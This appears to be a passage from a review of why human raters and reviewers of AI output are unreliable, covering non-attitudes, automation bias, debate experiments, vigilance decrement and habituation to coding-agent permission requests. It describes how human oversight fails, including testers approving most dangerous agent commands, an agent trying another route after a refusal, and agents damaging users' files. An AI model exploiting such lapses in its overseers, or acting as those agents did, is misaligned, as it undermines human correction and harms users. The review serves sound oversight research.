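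They then looked at 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by 15 points or more, and sorted them by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers from people who have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were often only weakly related. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can shift dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option. In PRISM, one rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

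Another 14 cases looked like constructed preferences. One rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Such an answer can reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. Four more cases looked like careless reading, and the last looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a group that the researchers had selected for its inconsistency, so the percentage doesn't apply to ratings in general. They also sorted the cases by their own judgement of the content, calling a case a non-attitude when the exchange seemed to offer no basis for a preference. A greeting was almost bound to be classed as one. But a rater might have a mild, steady liking for a polite greeting and use the scale differently from one day to the next.

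Wording also affected ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to differently worded requests with the same meaning. The scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The researchers treat this as a preference constructed from the surface of the text. But the rewording referred to maximising the reactor's power output, which may sound harmless to someone who knows little about reactors. The rater could have held a firm view about sabotage without recognising that the second request involved it.

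A developer should respond to each cause differently. If a rater has no opinion, Ghafouri and colleagues would discard her answer or give it less weight. If the question shaped her answer, they would improve the question. They argue that a more elaborate noise model can't replace sorting answers by cause, because it would treat an answer with no opinion behind it and an answer that depends on context as different amounts of noise.

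Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases results in one direction. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This could partly reflect the limits of the scale, because a rater who gives nearly every request 100 will look both severe and perfectly consistent. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

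## Confirmation bias and deference to the AI

A rater who has no firm view of a question may assume that the AI answered it correctly. This is often sensible, because the AI may have far more information about the subject than she does. But a rater who always agrees will never find a mistake, and finding mistakes is one of the main reasons for asking her.

### When agreement is a bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Suppose a rater thinks the contract in a legal question is valid. She searches for reasons why such contracts are valid, closely reads a page that supports her view and skims one that doesn't. Her belief could have come from the AI, a colleague or her own first guess.

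Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little attention to contrary evidence. A rater might approve an AI's summary that dates an event to 1987, although the article beside it gives 1978. Confirmation bias can make this worse. If she believes an answer because an AI gave it, she may notice mainly the evidence for it when she checks.

Relying on an AI is justified when a person has good reason to think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and would change their mind given strong enough evidence to the contrary. A single click of approval doesn't show whether the reliance is justified. People can also rely on machines too little. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans overall.

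### A rater who cannot check

Suppose a rater judges an AI's answers to 100 questions, each with two options. She knows that the AI is right 75% of the time, but she cannot check any particular answer. She could agree every time, or she could object whenever an answer seems suspicious, which would lead her to reject 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers rejected (of 25) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
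|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Objects when suspicious | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Always agreeing with the AI gives the higher accuracy, and a rational person in her position would do so if all mistakes were equally bad. If her own hunches are right 55% of the time, independently of the AI, a hunch against its answer lowers the chance that the answer is right only from 75% to 71%. She would need evidence that is right more than 75% of the time to justify overruling the AI.

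But a rater who always agrees merely copies the AI's answers, so the developer learns nothing from her. The suspicious rater finds 10 errors and wrongly rejects 15 good answers. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good answer, as it might be when the answers are drug doses. Overall accuracy becomes even less informative as the AI improves. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a rater who always agrees scores 95% and still finds no errors.

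### Questioning a chatbot that is usually right

In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Workers gave a probability for each option, questioned a chatbot, and then gave their probabilities again. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Each worker got three questions that the chatbot had answered correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand, and one that it had answered incorrectly. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 according to the description of the method, but a version of GPT-4 according to the opening of the paper's section on this study.

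On their own, workers were right 55% of the time. After questioning the chatbot, they were right 71% of the time, significantly below the chatbot's 75%. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions (38%) that the chatbot got wrong. This implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions it got right, so their results closely resemble those of the suspicious rater in the example.

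Even 72 overstates the number of errors that people detected. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In another 12, the worker learned nothing useful, made a lucky slip, already knew the answer or broke the rules. In the remaining 40, workers caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

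Half of the workers first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each option. These workers moved less towards the chatbot's original answer. The conversation typically multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the other workers. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

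These results are compatible, because the chatbot was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Even a 16-point gain on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only four points. But the researchers had not planned to analyze the wrong answers separately, so the benefit needs confirming in another experiment.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

The workers in the first study had little time and no outside sources. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after their research. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

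Half of the freelancers also received six suggestions of things to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. Those who received the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, and did no better on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. This may be because the suggestions were poor. Experts who reviewed the ones for those questions thought that only about 40% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

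Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although confidence in wrong answers rose less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if its conclusion was false.

Greater confidence after research is not always a mistake. Suppose an answer rests on five claims, all of which are true if the answer is right, while one is false if it is wrong. A careful reader starts out 75% confident and checks two claims at random. If the answer is wrong, she has a 60% chance of missing the false claim. When both claims turn out to be true, she should therefore raise her confidence to:

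0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 83%

She will do this for 60% of wrong answers. For the other 40%, she finds the false claim and her confidence drops to zero. Her average confidence in wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 50%. The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so something must have misled them.

Confirmation bias is a plausible cause, but the sources may also have been misleading. GPT-4 got 12 of the 48 questions wrong, and the web pages a layperson finds on those subjects may lead to the same errors. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the freelancers with people who investigated the same 12 questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

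Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked without any AI. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as the freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but seeing an answer that was right 75% of the time gave the freelancers no obvious advantage.

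### How a team can win without detecting errors

Earlier work had been more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested people on factual knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). They found that people who could question an AI model answered more questions correctly than either the model or people working alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual test, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

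That strategy can make a team better than both its members. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which makes her right 47.5% of the time. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she is right 72% of the time:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

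She has not caught any errors by examining the model's reasoning. Once the model knows everything she knows, the strategy gives her no advantage over it. This is why Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few of their participants knew.

However, the length of a conversation is weak evidence about a person's strategy, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which they would be more likely to get wrong anyway. The reanalysis also found no link between length and accuracy on the reading test, where the team had again done better than the model alone. Some of the gain there may have come from a real combination of skills.

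Deference doesn't guarantee good results either, since people may defer on the wrong questions. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though the review found no clear difference in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Correcting an AI's suggestions

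Beck and colleagues studied a task in which people could check the answers themselves. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers chose the figures, so they controlled which were wrong. Workers marked each suggestion as correct or incorrect, and only the last seven counted towards their accuracy. The workers scored about 67%, whereas someone who always agreed would have scored 43%, because four of those seven suggestions were wrong.

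Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, so many of the missed errors may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than excessive trust. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

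Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, which made rejecting it more work than accepting it. These workers accepted more wrong suggestions, which Beck and colleagues emphasise, but they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. A similar rule for chatbot ratings, such as asking for a written reason only when a rater rejects an answer, might also encourage approval.

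Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Most of the scored suggestions were wrong, which gave sceptical workers an advantage, so this doesn't show that sceptics make better raters in general.

Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 25% of right ones, while an enthusiast rejects 60% and 15%. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is right 72% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right 74.5% of the time and the enthusiast 82.5%, although the sceptic still finds more of the errors.

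The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. This had no clear effect on how workers judged the other seven. Three examples may be too few to change someone's trust in AI, and acceptance may grow only after much more repetition.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people would accept wrong answers to puzzles they could solve by thinking. They used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle from a related test, a runner overtakes the person in second place. Many people say the runner is now in first place, but the correct answer is second.

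In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Instructions hidden from the participants made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

People who worked alone were right 46% of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were right 71% of the time when it was programmed to be right and 31.5% when it was programmed to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

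The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes answers from people who didn't consult the chatbot. Participants consulted it on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on those where they did.

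Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as deliberately using a calculator for part of a problem. Across their three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

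Shaw and Nave count every case in the first group as surrender, but that group would also include anyone who thought carefully about the chatbot's answer and found it convincing. Trusting the chatbot wasn't necessarily unreasonable either, because people may have known from experience that ordinary chatbots are good at such puzzles. The experiments show more clearly that people often didn't do the small amount of work that would have revealed the error.

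Time pressure made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more trusting. In the second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had no limit. On puzzles without the chatbot, people with the time limit were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for the others. When they consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. Among people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, those under time pressure were less likely to find the right one, partly because the researchers counted running out of time as an error.

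### Paying people to be accurate

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered about half of 450 people $0.20 and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told this group after every puzzle whether they had been right. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the rewards and feedback raised the rate at which they rejected its answer from 20% to 42%. The rewarded group also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything.

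The people with rewards and feedback also became better at solving puzzles without the chatbot, getting 64% right compared with 42% for the others. When people had access to the chatbot and it was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 31%. The extra effort raised accuracy in both situations, but it did not shrink the gap between them, which was about 19 points with rewards and feedback and about 12 points without.

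Other attempts to pay for accuracy had less success.

| Experiment | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | £6 if an AI that imitated the worker's questioning became at least 10 points more accurate | No significant effect |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | $15 per right answer, for the later recruits only | Confidence in wrong answers still rose after research |
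| Beck and colleagues | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No significant effect |
| Shaw and Nave | $0.20 and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | More rejection of wrong answers |

The failures are easy to explain. Nobody in Recchia and colleagues' first study earned the £6, which depended on how well an AI could use the worker's methods. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the average worker could expect to win 7.5 pence (a one in ten chance of £0.75) on top of basic pay of £1.95. The $15 reward was much larger, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and they also changed the instructions at the same time.

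Money can make people try harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Most adults can solve a short puzzle if they think for longer, whereas someone who doesn't understand the rules of evidence may still be wrong after 20 minutes of research. Shaw and Nave's feedback may also have mattered more than their payments, because it showed people when the chatbot had misled them, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. A developer could give similar feedback on gold items, but not on questions whose answers it doesn't know.

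### Why debate helped human judges

Debate is a scalable oversight method in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope true answers will be easier to defend than false ones.

Two experiments found that debate helped people judge answers correctly. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a text that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, called a consultant. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

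These results seem to conflict with those of Recchia and colleagues, but the studies made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues told their consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was right half the time, so always agreeing would have given 50% accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' chatbot gave the answer it preferred (open consultancy), and always agreeing gave 75% accuracy.

This difference alone could produce much of the contrast. Suppose a judge with one adviser is right 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 50% of the time when the adviser is wrong. Suppose also a judge who hears a debate is right 75% of the time, whichever answer the AI prefers.

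| How often the adviser is right | Always agreeing | Judge with one adviser | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 78.5% | 75% |

Debate beats a single adviser by ten points in the first row but by only 2.5 in the second, where it does only as well as always agreeing with the adviser. In the third row it does worse than a single adviser, even though the judge is as good at judging debates as before. In every row, the judge would still catch 75% of the adviser's errors with debate, compared with 50% with a single adviser.

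Judges' beliefs about the AI may also affect their decisions. A judge who hears two opposing sides and doesn't know which answer the AI prefers has little reason to favour either. Recchia and colleagues' workers read arguments for both options, but they could then ask the chatbot which option was right, and they knew that its answer was usually correct. The researchers expect the same problem outside the laboratory, because people who evaluate a powerful model will often know or guess what it would claim.

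Judges in the text-based debates also had better evidence, because the debaters could quote the text and judges did not have to rely only on an adviser's word. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the chatbot wrote each argument without responding to the other, and workers had no outside source to settle disputed points of law.

The results agree more closely on questions where the AI is wrong. Reading both arguments seemed to help Recchia and colleagues' workers on those questions, as debate is meant to. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues that found the same pattern with weaker AI models as judges. Debate did not consistently beat open consultancy overall, but it did when the AI under examination was wrong. The AI judges lost some accuracy when that AI was right, a loss that Recchia and colleagues did not find with people.

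Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser in which any scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

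## Habituation and the loss of attention to rare errors

A reviewer who questions an AI's first few answers may stop doing so after hundreds of good ones. One possible cause is habituation, in which a response to a stimulus weakens with repetition. Habituation is often useful because it lets people work without being startled by every familiar sound. It becomes a problem when a bad output looks much like the good ones before it.

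### Why a reviewer may check less over time

Suppose a developer approves or rejects the commands that an AI agent proposes. She spends ten seconds on each command in her first week and two seconds by her tenth. She may have habituated, but she may also be tired, have learned to read commands faster, or have come to trust the agent because she has found so few bad commands. More than one of these explanations may be true, and it takes further tests to tell them apart because her reading time is consistent with all four.

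| Alternative to habituation | Test | Result if she has habituated | Result if the alternative is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Change how the requests look, without giving her a break | She reads carefully again | She still skims |
| Learning | Plant some bad commands | She catches fewer than in her first week | She catches at least as many |
| Earned trust | Tell her that the agent has become less reliable | She means to check more but soon skims again | She checks more for as long as the agent is unreliable |

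*Habituation to pain* explains that habituation excludes tiredness by definition. Researchers tell habituation from fatigue by looking for dishabituation, the return of a response after something new and striking happens. A break can't separate the two, because both lessen with rest. *Learning in Plants* lists recovery after a long period without the stimulus among the normal features of habituation.

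*Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes such a test on fruit flies that had stopped jumping in response to a repeated odour. The researchers shook the flies for 75 seconds and tried the odour again. When the earlier odours had come at least a minute apart, shaken flies jumped more than flies that had only rested. This suggests that the flies had habituated, because shaking would not have revived tired muscles. When the odours had come closer together, shaking helped no more than rest did, which suggests that those flies were tired.

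### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer that moved one small step each second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in every half-hour, or once in every 150 steps, the pointer moved twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to report it.

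Watchers caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 75% in the second, and their performance fell more slowly after that. This decline during a long watch is called the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive through a session of around two hours.

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. This fits both fatigue and habituation. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, reports that scientists still disagree on how changes in alertness affect the ability to detect signals. *Beyond detection rate* points out that when detections fall, watchers may be seeing signals less well or may have become more reluctant to report them.

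The clock test is more like monitoring an AI agent's actions as they scroll past than like comparing two answers, because a double step is visible only for a moment, while an answer stays on the screen until the rater moves on.

### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss rare things that stay in view, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that tested this with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

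Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets really are rare in the work of radiologists and airport security staff. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women.

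According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, part of the effect can come from a habit of answering "absent" too quickly. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because forcing people to answer more slowly did not increase their detection of rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later tested this and six other changes to the task, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts with common targets and feedback increased detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they had made people more willing to report a target.

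In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Mind wandering and a reluctance to report a target could both contribute, but they call for different remedies, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered may not have looked at the error, while a reluctant one may have seen it and let it pass.

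### One bad output in 500

If a reviewer reads 100 AI outputs a day and one in 500 is bad, she will see about one bad output in a five-day week and none on 82% of days.

At first she flags 90% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. In 500 outputs, she therefore flags about ten good ones and 0.9 bad ones on average. The share of her flags that are right is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 499 × 0.02) = 8%

If half of the outputs had been bad, 98% of the reviewer's flags would have been right, with no change in her ability to spot problems. Because errors are rare in the outputs she actually reviews, she has learned that her suspicions are usually mistaken.

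She may respond by demanding stronger evidence before she flags anything. Suppose she now flags 60% of bad outputs and 0.2% of good ones.

| Per 500 outputs | Good outputs flagged | Bad outputs missed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| After the change | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

She makes far fewer mistakes in total, which will please the people whose work she used to hold up, but she misses four times as many bad outputs. The change is an improvement only if missing a bad output is less than about 30 times as harmful as flagging a good one. That may be true when the bad output is a clumsy product description, but not when it is a command that deletes a customer's files.

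She could also save time by checking less thoroughly. If a full check takes five minutes and catches 90% of bad outputs, while a glance takes 30 seconds and catches 30%, fully checking 500 outputs takes an extra 37.5 hours and catches 0.6 more bad ones. Each additional catch therefore takes about 62 hours. A reviewer who knows this and chooses to glance is acting on earned trust, whereas a habituated reviewer may glance without deciding to and may still believe that she is checking everything.

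### People who stop noticing security warnings

Some of the most detailed measurements of habituation in computer users come from studies of security warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 four times each with changes in appearance, such as a red background or a jiggling motion. The researchers also showed new images of ordinary software each day as a baseline, because fatigue should reduce responses to new images too.

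Activity in the brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated. The number of times people's eyes settled on a warning fell too, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Both measures showed less habituation to the warnings that changed.

The people in the first experiment were lying in a scanner and had nothing to protect, so the researchers ran a second experiment on people's own phones. For 15 weekdays, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had learned to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see a warning that always looked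 the same and others to see one whose appearance kept changing.

Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students who saw the fixed warning refused 55%, and those who saw the changing one refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. These students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation can occur even with only a few warnings a day.

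The comparison between the groups is the strongest part of the study. Both groups did the same work for the same three weeks, and the risky apps harmed neither, so fatigue and earned trust should have affected them about equally. That leaves the warning's appearance as the likely cause of the 21-point difference. If red or moving warnings were just more alarming, the groups should have differed from the start. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings is harder to explain. They may also have habituated, become bored with the task, or concluded that the apps were safe.

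People who no longer read a warning can't learn anything new from it. Vance and colleagues summarise a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message many times in quick succession. When its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

### How developers respond to an AI agent's requests

Coding agents write software and run commands on a person's computer, and many ask for permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

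Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a dangerous request. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

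The drop fits fatigue as well as it fits habituation. Anthropic does not report randomizing the timing, so testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Repetition within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit from their own work or cared little about a computer that held none of their files. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with automatic checks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

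Experience changes how people supervise a coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users had stopped approving each action and instead intervened when something went wrong. This is plausible, though only some interruptions are corrections. In 17% of interruptions, people stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

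Careful habits in one task do not always carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents often approved actions this way more than those who did not, possibly because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

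In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub during 2025. To look for changes within individual reviewers, they compared the earliest tenth of the 11,429 reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
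| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so having less to read does not explain why reviewers approved more of them.

Yu and colleagues think that habituation under a growing workload fits the results best, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who approves a change has less need to comment on it. The study didn't measure code quality, and the main agents all received updates during the period. If their code improved, careful reviewers would have approved more of it and found less to criticise. The results therefore fit earned trust about as well as habituation.

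### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

A user's approval rate alone can't show which requests she rejected, how many deserved rejection, or whether she read any of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful user who rejects exactly those 30 and a careless user who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless user stops only about one of the harmful requests.

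She may also have had no way to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that in 31 of them, the request gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instruction. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there were no individual decisions to measure. An agent's developer could mistake all these approvals for satisfaction with what the agent did.

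*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This matters because some systems could use past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then tried another route. Someone in that position may start approving requests because refusing seems pointless.

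A fall in the approval rate would be just as ambiguous. If a user sets harmless commands to be approved automatically, she reviews only the doubtful ones. She may then reject a larger share of the requests she reviews, even if she judges each one as before.

### Raters who see disturbing content

Raters who label violent or abusive material may come to find it less shocking. This could affect their health, their labels, or both. A rater can have nightmares without any change in how she applies the guidelines. She can also start to pass material that she would once have called harmful, even though she feels well.

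Some evidence suggests that exposure can change people's judgements. In 2018 Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski reported a small experiment in which repeated exposure to hate speech made people less sensitive to it than a control group. In their two larger surveys, people who often encountered hate speech in everyday life also tended to be less sensitive to it, but people who mind it less may also do less to avoid it. None of these studies tested trained raters with written guidelines.

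A rater's threshold may also depend on what else is in her queue. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people judging whether dots were blue or purple began to call some purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. In another task, people began to call innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. Warning people about the effect and paying them to resist it did not remove it. If the same process works in reverse, a rater whose queue fills with extreme violence may stop calling a mild threat harmful.

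This seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect, in which people report rare targets less often. A 2021 study by Wanyi Lyu and colleagues found that the direction of the change depended on feedback. People who learned after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while people without feedback became more willing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of this question. Raters often get no feedback except on gold items, so a rater with few harmful items in her queue might label too many borderline ones as harmful.

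A developer could test for such shifts by randomly assigning raters to queues with much or little disturbing material, then showing both groups the same borderline items every few weeks. If only the raters who saw much disturbing material became more lenient, exposure would be the likely cause. But their more lenient labels may be correct. For example, a new rater may label a news report of a massacre as harmful because it upsets her, and later learn that the guidelines allow it. Comparing her labels with experts' labels for the same items would show whether she had moved towards the guidelines or away from them.

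## Fatigue, time of day and mood

Raters' standards can also shift within a day as they tire, get hungry or work past their usual bedtime. The most extensive evidence comes from people who label search results for Microsoft's Bing. They gave different scores at different hours and tended to give higher scores the longer they worked. Tiredness is harder to establish as the cause, and some of the best-known studies of tired decision-makers have not held up well.

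### Fatigue, boredom, sleepiness and low motivation

Fatigue is a decline in effort or performance that is caused by time spent working and reversed by rest. Suppose a rater checks answers carefully at nine in the morning and skims them by noon. If fatigue is the reason, an hour away from work should make her careful again, even if she returns to the same task.

Boredom is the wish to be doing something else. A bored rater should improve as soon as she moves to a more interesting task of equal difficulty, even without rest. Sleepiness depends on how long she has been awake, how well she slept and her body clock. She can be sleepy before she has rated anything, and an hour's break won't help much unless she naps. A rater with low motivation doesn't think careful work is worth the effort, so she may skim from the first answer of the day.

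*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a simple formula for raters' effort. A rater judges each pair carefully with probability η (eta), and otherwise picks an answer at random. If careful raters would choose answer A 80% of the time and η is 0.7, the share who choose A is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

With β at 1, A's estimated lead falls from 1.39 points to 0.90. In the paper, raters may choose η in response to how the developer rewards them, which describes low motivation. A fatigued rater's η would instead fall during a shift and recover after a rest.

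A long, dull shift can produce several of these states at once. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies in which online workers became more bored and tired, with mixed effects on the quality of their work.

### How the Bing study worked

Thomas and colleagues analysed records from Bing's routine work, in which judges scored how well web pages met a search query on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 100. A good page had to be on topic, authoritative and recent. The judges rated search results rather than chatbot answers, so the effect sizes may not carry over to AI ratings.

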